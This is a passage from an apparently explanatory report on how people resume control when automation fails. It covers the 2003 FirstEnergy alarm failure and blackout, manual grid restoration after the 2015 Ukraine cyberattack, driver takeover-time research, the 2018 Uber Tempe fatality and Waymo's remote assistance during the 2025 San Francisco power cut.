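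These rules ensure that the people in the control room know the plant and have recently shown that they can handle certain emergencies. They address part of what went wrong at Unit 1, since a crew that practised a loss of power every year would probably have used the isolation condenser in training and might have learned how its valves behave. The minimum number of shifts is weaker protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a shift counts if the person holds a crew position that requires a licence, so an operator can meet the quota on quiet shifts, which Bainbridge thought taught almost nothing.

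Drills are also limited to situations that somebody has thought of. An obvious drill after Fukushima is to black out a simulator's control panel, but the instructor would still have to decide in advance what the reactor was doing, and the next emergency may depend on some other overlooked connection, like the one between the condenser's valves and the batteries. The operators' licensing rules don't cover most of the people who had to improvise at Fukushima, such as the emergency centre staff, the electricians and the contractors on the fire engines.

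Gan and Gan argue that counting practice and testing at fixed intervals is not enough. They propose that an organization state what people must be able to detect without the automation, and ensure that this ability lasts until help can take effect. At Daiichi the first fire engines from outside arrived between 06:00 and 07:00 the next morning, about fifteen hours after the power failed.

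## Two power grids: a silent alarm failure in 2003 and a return to manual control in 2015

On 14 August 2003, the alarms stopped working in the Ohio control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy. The operators still had working screens and, unlike the crew of Unit 1 at Fukushima, did not know that anything had failed. Over the next hour and a half, three major power lines in their area failed. By 16:13 a blackout had spread across parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

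In December 2015, operators at three Ukrainian companies lost the use of their control systems in a cyberattack. The power went out immediately, and crews restored it within hours by operating the switches manually.

### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

Nobody can watch every line and generator on a large grid, so a computer alerts the operators when a line disconnects ("trips") or a measurement goes outside its limits. When a line trips, its power immediately shifts to other lines. Industry rules therefore required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any single line or generator, and to restore that ability within 30 minutes of a loss. The operators' last resort is load shedding, deliberately cutting power to some customers to save the rest of the grid.

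The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from computer records, interviews and recorded telephone calls. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then apparently stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until it overflowed the program's memory buffers. After that, no alarms appeared on the screens or in the printed log. FirstEnergy's alarm system also had no warning for its own failure, though such systems can include one.

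At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed and a backup took over automatically. The program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. Pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last value they had received as a flat line, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

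Both server failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's information technology (IT) staff, who did not tell the operators. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, saw from the diagnostics that all the expected programs were running, and believed they had solved the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, but they did not ask the operators whether it was working. According to FirstEnergy, the IT staff first heard about the missing alarms from an operator at 15:42. The operators had also received hints of a problem from callers, who told them from 14:19 onwards that several remote terminals were down.

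Most of the readings on the operators' screens were still correct, and the computer was sending accurate data to neighbouring companies. Operators who knew that the alarms had stopped could have kept watch by checking the displays one by one, although this would have been slow, and the most important of the many screens would have been hard to pick out.

### What the telephone calls told the operators

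Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three of the 345-kilovolt lines that carried power towards Cleveland and Akron. Each line tripped after touching a tree that had grown too tall. None was loaded above its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44 per cent of it. The alarm failure did not cause the trips, but it hid them from the operators, who did nothing to relieve the remaining lines.

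Meanwhile, the control room kept getting calls from outside, including from staff at American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company, and at MISO and PJM, which coordinated the grid across large regions.

| Time | Caller | Information | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | A line the two companies share tripped and reconnected at 14:27. | Operators have seen no sign of it. |
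| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the site confirms the trip. | An operator repeats that he has no alarms and sees no problem. |
| About 15:35 | Two power plants, a dispatcher and another FirstEnergy control centre | Voltage spikes, a "bump" and triggered fault recorders | Operators begin to think something is wrong, but not on their own system. |
| 15:36 | MISO | One line would be overloaded if another failed. The other has in fact already failed. | FirstEnergy later says it discovered an earlier line failure while following up this call. Investigators find no record of this. |
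| 15:42 | Perry nuclear plant | The voltage swings are continuing, and the plant may not stay connected. | At about the same time, an operator tells IT staff that nothing seems to be updating. |
| 15:45 | AEP | More lines are overloaded. | Operators recognise that the shared line is out of service. |
| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | They have seen a line hit a tree, but they name the wrong line. | The line they name is still carrying power, which adds to the confusion. |
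| 15:56 | PJM | Another major line, Sammis–Star, seems to be dangerously overloaded. | Operators cannot confirm this and think AEP has lost equipment. |

The operator who spoke to the IT staff at 15:42 said, "I think we've got something seriously sick." This remark, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised a computer problem, apart from one operator's log entry about lost alarms, which is marked 14:14 but may have been written later.

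Until then, the operators had taken the lack of alarms as evidence that their callers were wrong, which is an example of automation bias. Their reasoning would have made sense if the alarms had been reliable, but the program had failed before, and one employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual. A missing alarm, unlike a false one, gave the operators nothing to check, but they could have checked AEP's reports against the circuit breaker positions on their own screens. They did so only after AEP told them that the shared line had tripped and stayed out.

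Each call described only a small part of the problem, and the operators seldom shared what they had heard. The operator responsible for voltage worked across the hall from those who managed the lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. FirstEnergy's control room also lacked the large wall map of the grid that many control rooms have, which might have shown the operators where lines had failed.

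Working alarms might not have been enough, since neighbouring organizations had better information and did not solve the problem either. MISO received a signal that breakers on the first failed line had opened, but its software did not link the breakers to the line, and its staff discovered the loss only that evening. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to relieve an overloaded line by cutting power sales between companies, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, but the line failed about six minutes later. The task force calculated that the cuts would have made little difference anyway.

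### How long manual action could have helped

Just before the first line failed at 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Afterwards it no longer had the required margin. FirstEnergy had a program that could have revealed this by calculating what would happen if another line or generator failed. But its automatic mode had given trouble since 1995, so staff were supposed to run it by hand when they had questions about the state of the grid. This offered little protection against a silent failure, which would give them no reason to run it. Nobody consulted the program that afternoon, presumably because nobody yet suspected a problem.

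The task force modelled whether shedding 500 or 1,000 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have helped. These cuts might not have saved the third line, which had already touched a tree, but in the model they prevented the later loss of the Sammis–Star line. Smaller lines then began to fail, which put more load on those that remained. By the time Sammis–Star tripped at 16:05:57, the necessary cut had grown to 1,500 megawatts, more than a fifth of the area's demand. The task force concluded that a cut of this size before then could have averted the wider blackout.

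FirstEnergy's operators would have had difficulty cutting off 1,500 megawatts in time, even if they had understood the emergency immediately. They had 24 minutes after an operator reported the computer problem at 15:42. The company had no automatic load shedding and few breakers that could disconnect customers by remote control. Its load-shedding plan was for shortages of generation and relied partly on sending people out to switch groups of customers off in turn. If someone had noticed the stalled alarms soon after 14:14, the staff would have had almost two hours to find the problem and send people out.

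The operators were also poorly prepared for the decision. They had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. Their industry certification covered little about emergencies. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet FirstEnergy never declared an emergency or tried to shed load. Operators and IT staff discussed restarting the whole computer system but decided against it because they would have had even less information during the restart. A full restart early the next morning restored the alarms.

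After Sammis–Star tripped, nobody could have stopped the blackout by hand. Lines kept failing fairly slowly until 16:08:59, when the failures began to spread much faster. Protective devices responded to heavy loads as they would to short circuits and disconnected more lines. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Most of New England kept its power, partly because it had enough generation and its automatic equipment shed load quickly.

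### Rules on alarms and training

Bainbridge had asked who would notice if an alarm system failed. NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, now requires an automated monitor to notify operators when the alarm program fails (standard *TOP-010-1*). NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the monitor can be part of the same computer system, but it must keep working if the alarm program stalls.

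The rule fits the failure at FirstEnergy, where the automatic pages went to IT staff and the backup server took over the program in its stalled state. The monitor can fail too, but the operators would lose their alarms without warning only if the monitor and the alarm system both failed. Even a working monitor only issues a takeover request. The operators still have to know how to watch the grid without alarms, which they rarely do in normal work.

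In February 2004, NERC directed grid organizations to give their operators at least five days of emergency training and drills a year, with realistic simulations. The task force also wanted operators and IT staff trained to recognise when automation was behaving abnormally. It proposed that an expert panel consider how to test whether operators could cope with unforeseen situations, since existing tests mostly covered facts. Like pilots' rehearsed emergencies, a drill announced in advance would not give operators practice at noticing that something had gone wrong, which FirstEnergy's operators found hardest.

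### Ukraine: restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers hit three Ukrainian power distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another. These companies take power from the high-voltage network and deliver it to homes and businesses through substations. The substations contain circuit breakers, heavy switches that can connect or disconnect whole districts and that operators usually control remotely.

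Kyivoblenergo, one of the companies, had 30 substations disconnected for three hours, starting at about 15:35, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the SANS cybersecurity institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. An early account reported by NDTV says about 80,000 customers of another company, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, had no power for six hours. Altogether, the outages affected up to 225,000 customers and lasted several hours, according to E-ISAC.

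The operators lost their view of the network as well as their control of it. An investigator quoted in Insurance Journal's *Hackers Caused Ukraine Outage with Malware & Remote Power Cut* (2016) said the attackers had "sort of blinded them in every way possible". A flood of telephone calls also tied up one company's customer-service centre, making it harder for customers to report outages.

The companies responded by working without the control system. Staff disconnected the affected workstations and servers from the grid, and crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which was possible because the breakers also had local controls. The high-voltage network was still live, so closing a breaker could restore power to a district without anyone restarting a power station.

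After the companies restored the supply, they still needed someone at each substation without remote control to check or change the position of its breakers. A US government report found that the sites were still running under "constrained operations" more than two months later, NDTV reported.

### Comparing Ohio and Ukraine

The Ukrainian failure was much easier to recognise because the power was off. The operators may not have known the state of every breaker, but they didn't need a working alarm to know they had an emergency. In Ohio, most customers still had power while the grid was losing its ability to survive the next fault, so the evidence was in measurements and telephone calls that the operators could explain away.

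Operators in both cases had some means of working manually. FirstEnergy's had telephones, mostly valid readings, staff they could send to substations and the authority to cut off customers. They could have used all of these from 14:14 had they known they needed to. FirstEnergy's operators kept a partly working computer system running because they feared having less information during a restart, while the Ukrainians disconnected theirs. Disconnecting was less risky for the Ukrainians because their customers were already without power and they had another way to operate their breakers.

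The skills of the staff are harder to compare. Restoring thirty substations in three hours suggests that Kyivoblenergo's crews knew where to go and how to switch the equipment safely. But closing a breaker is a familiar task for a substation crew, and in Rasmussen's terms they could mostly rely on rules they knew. FirstEnergy's operators had to diagnose an unstructured emergency without training for it. The quicker recovery in Ukraine is therefore weak evidence that its staff were more capable.

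The time pressure also differed. In Ohio, the operators had about an hour between the first line failure and the loss of Sammis–Star, but they did not know they had a deadline. The load they needed to shed grew as they waited. In Ukraine, a slower response would have left customers without power for longer, in winter, but there was no comparable cascade to stop.

The Ukrainian outage is a good argument for keeping equipment that people can operate by hand, at least in local networks that crews can restore one substation at a time. But a company that keeps its manual breakers and no longer employs enough people to reach and operate them will recover much more slowly.

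### Spain and Portugal: too fast for manual rescue

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 developed too quickly for anyone to stop it by hand. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further. Operators had damped earlier power swings, but this had also raised the voltage, though it was still within limits. The first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and within 24 seconds the grid had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Operators in Spain had to manually switch the shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic load shedding came on but could not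 stop a collapse that began with excess voltage. The report calls for detailed study of how to activate such equipment automatically, according to Enlit, so part of the remedy may be more automation. Human skill mattered mainly in restoring power. Operators had to carry out black starts, which means starting power stations without outside electricity, building small working networks around them and joining these together. Some of the first attempts failed, and certain lines tripped repeatedly, but Spain had eight of these networks running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, about 12 and 16 hours after the blackout began.

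## Drivers taking back control from automated cars

Like the grid operators in Spain, drivers who take over from an automated car often have only seconds to act, but they usually have little or no training and may have been reading a moment earlier. More than a hundred experiments have timed these takeovers. Most measured how soon drivers touch the controls, which is a poor indicator of how well they then drive.

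### Watching the road or waiting for a request

Automated cars that still need a driver come in two kinds. In one, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in whenever something goes wrong, with or without a warning. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, calls this Level 2. An international rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers such systems. The driver remains responsible because the systems do not completely take over the driving, according to UNECE (2024), the UN commission that oversees the rule.

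At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for one such system, automated lane keeping. It applies to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While the system is on, the car must manage every situation, including its own failures. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations, with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h in 2023. Honda leased a small number of Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced a system in Germany in 2022 and BMW followed in 2024, both at first for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel call on remote helpers instead of a driver.

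Drivers can easily confuse Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, quote US government guidance that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same job may look the same to an average driver. They also argue that names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" have misled people about how much they still have to watch. A driver who treats a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3 is relying on a takeover request that the car may not make.

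### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or from the appearance of the danger if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. To find out what speeds up or delays a takeover, the paper compared conditions within the same experiment.

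| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

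The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time. They check their mirrors and adjust their seats first, so a slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one. In one experiment, drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average. In another, drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

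Most experiments have tested urgent takeovers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, instead studied takeovers without time pressure, such as those at a planned motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to take control. At 70 mph, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton want designers to allow for this whole range, not just the average. Eriksson also warned that giving only seven seconds' notice of a routine handover could make drivers swerve or brake harshly needlessly.

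The average of 2.7 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how much notice a car should give. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and the published averages leave out people who never responded. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same drivers went through several conditions, so many had recently practised a takeover, whereas a car's owner might go months without an urgent request. Only five experiments used a real car. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't show how much time is safe.

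### Touching the controls and being ready to drive

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, broke the takeover into steps. On a test track, 33 Volvo employees rode in a car that seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat secretly controlled it. After half an hour, the car asked them to take over, either 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach a stationary inflatable car. The vehicle in front hid this obstacle until about three seconds before the test car would reach it.

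| Average time after the request | 9 seconds' notice | 18 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the dashboard message | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| A hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| First look at the road | 3.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Automation switched off | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Eyes on the road until the obstacle | 5.7 s | 9.3 s |

On average, the drivers had a hand on the wheel at least three seconds before their eyes settled on the road. Those with more notice had less reason to keep looking ahead, so the last row does not measure exactly how long people need to understand the traffic. One driver had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook when the request came. She needed more time to put things away and move her legs.

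None of the 33 drivers hit the obstacle. Those with 18 seconds' notice steered round it more gently, with peak sideways acceleration about 40 per cent lower than in the group with less notice. According to the paper's summary, drivers with the longer notice also braked earlier, but its detailed results suggest the opposite. Nine of the ten drivers who braked after the shorter notice started braking before the obstacle came into view, compared with two of the seven who braked after the longer notice.

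Other experiments also show that a quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, cite one in which a distracting task did not delay drivers in getting their hands back on the wheel but made their driving afterwards significantly worse. In another, practice helped drivers regain control sooner but did not improve how they looked at the road. A quick takeover can even be a sign of trouble, because people act fastest when they have the least time. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a 2013 simulator study in which drivers with five or seven seconds' notice steered late, strayed from their lanes, or braked and swerved two to three times as hard as drivers who had been in control throughout.

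Liang (2025) credits the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues with showing that longer notice improves the quality of takeovers. But Zhang and colleagues measured only the speed of takeovers, and cited an earlier review of eleven studies for the claim about quality. That review judged that less than seven seconds' notice is too short for a fully distracted driver.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still crashed

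At Level 2, safety depends on the driver's attention, and carmakers use reminders to keep drivers watching. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether watching is enough. Drivers supervised a highly reliable system on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automated car gave no warning. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking straight at the object. Telling drivers beforehand about the system's limits and their responsibility did not prevent these crashes.

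The drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. They had noticed the obstacle but realized too late, or not at all, that they had to act themselves. All of them had high trust in the system. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded.

Pipkorn and colleagues reused this scenario but added a takeover request. None of their 33 drivers hit the obstacle, whereas about nine would have at the earlier crash rate. The comparison is imperfect because these were separate experiments and Pipkorn's drivers had practised the handover several times. But the request made it clear whose job it was to drive. A driver who may look away until a dependable request arrives could well be safer than one who must watch a car that almost never needs help. However, takeover requests offer no protection against a failure that the car does not detect.

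Two simulator studies also found that drivers who are supposed to be watching respond poorly. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising the automation reacted to hazards later than people driving manually, and so came closer to a collision. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a Level 2 system reached its limits in a bend, and all 32 drivers drifted into the oncoming lane. When the car later braked for no reason, 25 of them failed to override it with the accelerator, although half of the 32 had received the kind of information found in a car's manual. The study concludes that legal expectations of drivers in such cars should be reconsidered.

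### Attention, memory and sleep

Drivers differ considerably in how well they take over. Schnebelen and colleagues gave 113 drivers a deliberately difficult task in a simulator. After reading for about six minutes in an automated car travelling at 110 km/h, the drivers had eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle. Two faster cars were approaching in the lane to the left, and the first of them disappeared into the blind spot after three seconds. Fifty drivers collided with something, usually that first car. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass, and 22 merged between them.

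The drivers also took nine tests of attention and mental control. The best statistical model linked success to memory for positions, hand-eye coordination and the distance a person drove each year. Drivers who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping an action crashed more, possibly because they had concentrated harder on their reading. The model classified 71 per cent of drivers correctly, but predicting success for everyone would have been right 56 per cent of the time. The researchers also picked this model from 32,767 combinations of measures, which probably makes it look more accurate than it is. The model would be a weak basis for deciding who may use an eyes-off car. After the drive, successful drivers correctly identified the positions and speeds of more of the surrounding vehicles, which suggests that they had better situation awareness.

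A sleeping driver cannot monitor the car or the road. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people who were short of sleep to nap in a simulator for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. The car then sounded an alarm, raised their seats and gave them 30 seconds to take over on a straight, empty road. They took 16.4 seconds on average, though in some sessions they were already awake when the alarm sounded.

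Drivers woken from deeper sleep made more errors than drivers who were already awake. In the first half minute of manual driving, their heart rates were about nine or ten beats a minute higher, but their brains still showed more of the slow waves typical of sleep. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that having to act at once puts stress on a brain that is not fully awake. They recommend against waking drivers from deeper sleep, and recommend giving them enough time to recover if it happens. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

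### The ten-second rule

At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 metres every second. The table shows how far it goes before the driver acts, and its total stopping distance if the driver then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared).

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance including the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 56 m | 111 m |
| 8 seconds | 222 m | 277 m |
| 10 seconds | 278 m | 333 m |

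At the 16.4 seconds that Tomzig's participants averaged, the car would go 456 metres before anyone touched the controls.

Under UN Regulation 157, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop. The system must keep driving safely for at least ten seconds after the request before it begins this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. Ten seconds was also considered adequate in a review of 17 experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues, with the caveat that it depends on the driver's state and the situation. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, who were under no time pressure, took much longer. Under the regulation, the car would start to stop by itself if a driver were that slow, possibly in its own lane, which is dangerous on a motorway but less so than moving with nobody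 in control.

Under the regulation, the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre if the car would have to brake at 5 metres per second squared or more to avoid a collision, because the driver is not expected to deal with a sudden obstacle in time. A car travelling at 100 km/h reaches this point about 77 metres from a stationary obstacle, or 2.8 seconds before impact.

The rules offer less protection against a driver who takes over before she is ready, because she can override the system at any time, even if she has not yet taken in the traffic. The car must switch off entertainment on its built-in screens when it issues a takeover request, but it can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand. Holding a device was one of the strongest causes of delayed takeovers in the meta-analysis.

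### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Uber was using the car to test its own automated driving system. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to monitor the system and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report.

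| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects her. The system changes the classification to "other" and treats her as stationary. |
| 4.2–2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle. |
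| 1.5 | It changes to "other" again, finds her partly in the car's path and plans to steer round her. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognises a hazard, but holds back braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | It begins to slow the car and sounds an alert. |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |

The system detected Herzberg early but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and with it the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

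Uber had also added the one-second delay deliberately, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator might take over, but the system gave her no signal that she needed to. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the system only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

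The alert came when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Even the fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis, 0.69 seconds, was more than three times as long as the operator had. An alert when the system first detected her might have been early enough. Drivers in the most urgent experiments took over in 2.25 seconds on average, which would have left more than three seconds, and a car travelling at 44 mph can stop in slightly less than that if it brakes hard. However, the system did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, so it had no basis for an earlier alert. Takeover experiments rarely cover this kind of failure. In the meta-analysis, 486 of the 520 averages came from drivers who received a takeover request.

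The operator was watching television on her phone, as *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* also recounts. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

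The NTSB also found that Uber had done little to prevent complacency. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, which left nobody to notice if the operator stopped watching. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Its test division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

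### How blame fell on the operator

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's main examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) are Three Mile Island and Air France 447. The French appeal court's later ruling against Air France and Airbus shows that blame does not always stay with the human operator.

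The Tempe case only partly fits the idea. The operator's job was to watch the road, and she chose to watch a programme instead, against company policy. But Uber had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring task, a kind of task that Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s had shown people do badly. It had also hardly checked whether she was doing it. The criminal case punished only the operator.

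Members of the public judge such crashes in much the same way. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 people one of five descriptions of a crash in which a car suddenly asked its driver to take over and she failed. The driver was either attentive or distracted, briefly or for longer, because she had chosen to read the news on the car's screen or because her mind had wandered. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but still put most of the blame on her. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points lower than the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. They blamed her about equally for the two kinds of distraction. The crashes were hypothetical and the drivers were not paid to monitor a test car, so the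 result shows a general tendency rather than what people thought about Tempe.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that drivers of Level 2 cars bear legal and moral responsibility without the information, training or control they would need to meet it. They also describe an interview study of 26 safety drivers, who do the same kind of work as the operator in Tempe. The drivers had learned to anticipate the system's mistakes and to brake or steer before it made them, and they relied heavily on tips from colleagues. Intervening early prevents crashes, but it can also hide the system's faults from the people who could fix them.

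Mukherjee and colleagues discuss a legal proposal by Rachum-Twaig and Perl to treat the driver of a partly automated car as a "supervisor", whose liability would depend on whether the car supplied adequate alerts and information. A court applying this test to the Tempe crash would have to weigh an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact against an operator who had not been looking at the road.

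## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: many vehicles asking for help at once

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it sends a request to remote staff when its software is uncertain what to do. These staff serve the whole fleet, and a car waits longer when many others need help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent more requests than its staff could answer promptly, and some waited at intersections for a reply. Stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance and got in the way of crews heading to two fires.

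### The car asks and a person advises

In remote assistance, a person advises a self-driving vehicle from a distance. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an agent, and it can use or reject the agent's reply. Some questions are trivial, such as whether the car is clean, while others concern driving, such as how to get round an obstacle. The agent takes over one decision, but the car controls the steering and brakes throughout.

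At any given time, about 70 agents are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Each agent waits in a pool, answers whichever request comes next, and returns to the pool, rather than watching particular vehicles.

Waymo gave more detail to US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies about the practice in February 2026. His office published the replies in one document, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026). According to Waymo's reply, agents answer in seconds on average, and the car usually resolves its question before the agent responds. About half the agents work in the Philippines. The rest work in Arizona and Michigan and include a senior team that handles collisions and talks to the police.

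The companies differ over whether a remote worker may ever drive. Tesla allows it as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, according to its reply. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. A passenger can do even less. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) describes a man who sat in a stationary Waymo for about ten minutes while two vandals smashed the windshield. He could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

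### What happened on 20 December

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from an agent that it is safe to cross, and waits for the reply. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

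The two detailed accounts of the day come from Waymo and the city. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The city's transport agency filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) on behalf of itself and the police, fire and emergency management departments.

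| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traffic lights start to go dark. Cars cross without notable problems for the first few hours. | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the outage, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it. | City |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins calling cars back because its own depots have lost power. | Waymo |
| About 3:00 | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. | City |
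| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation climb far above normal, and replies slow down. | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. | City |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue. Ten minutes later the dispatcher is still on hold. | City |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service and hurries to park its cars or recall them. | Waymo |
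| 6:00–8:00 | Reports of problem cars peak. | City |

During those eleven hours, Waymo counted 1,593 stops in the area, each lasting at least two minutes and involving a car that could not proceed without outside help. That is about two stops for each of the 829 cars, though some news reports misread the figure as more than 1,500 stranded cars. Waymo also cautioned that not every stop involved a dark signal, because other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary congestion caused some. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

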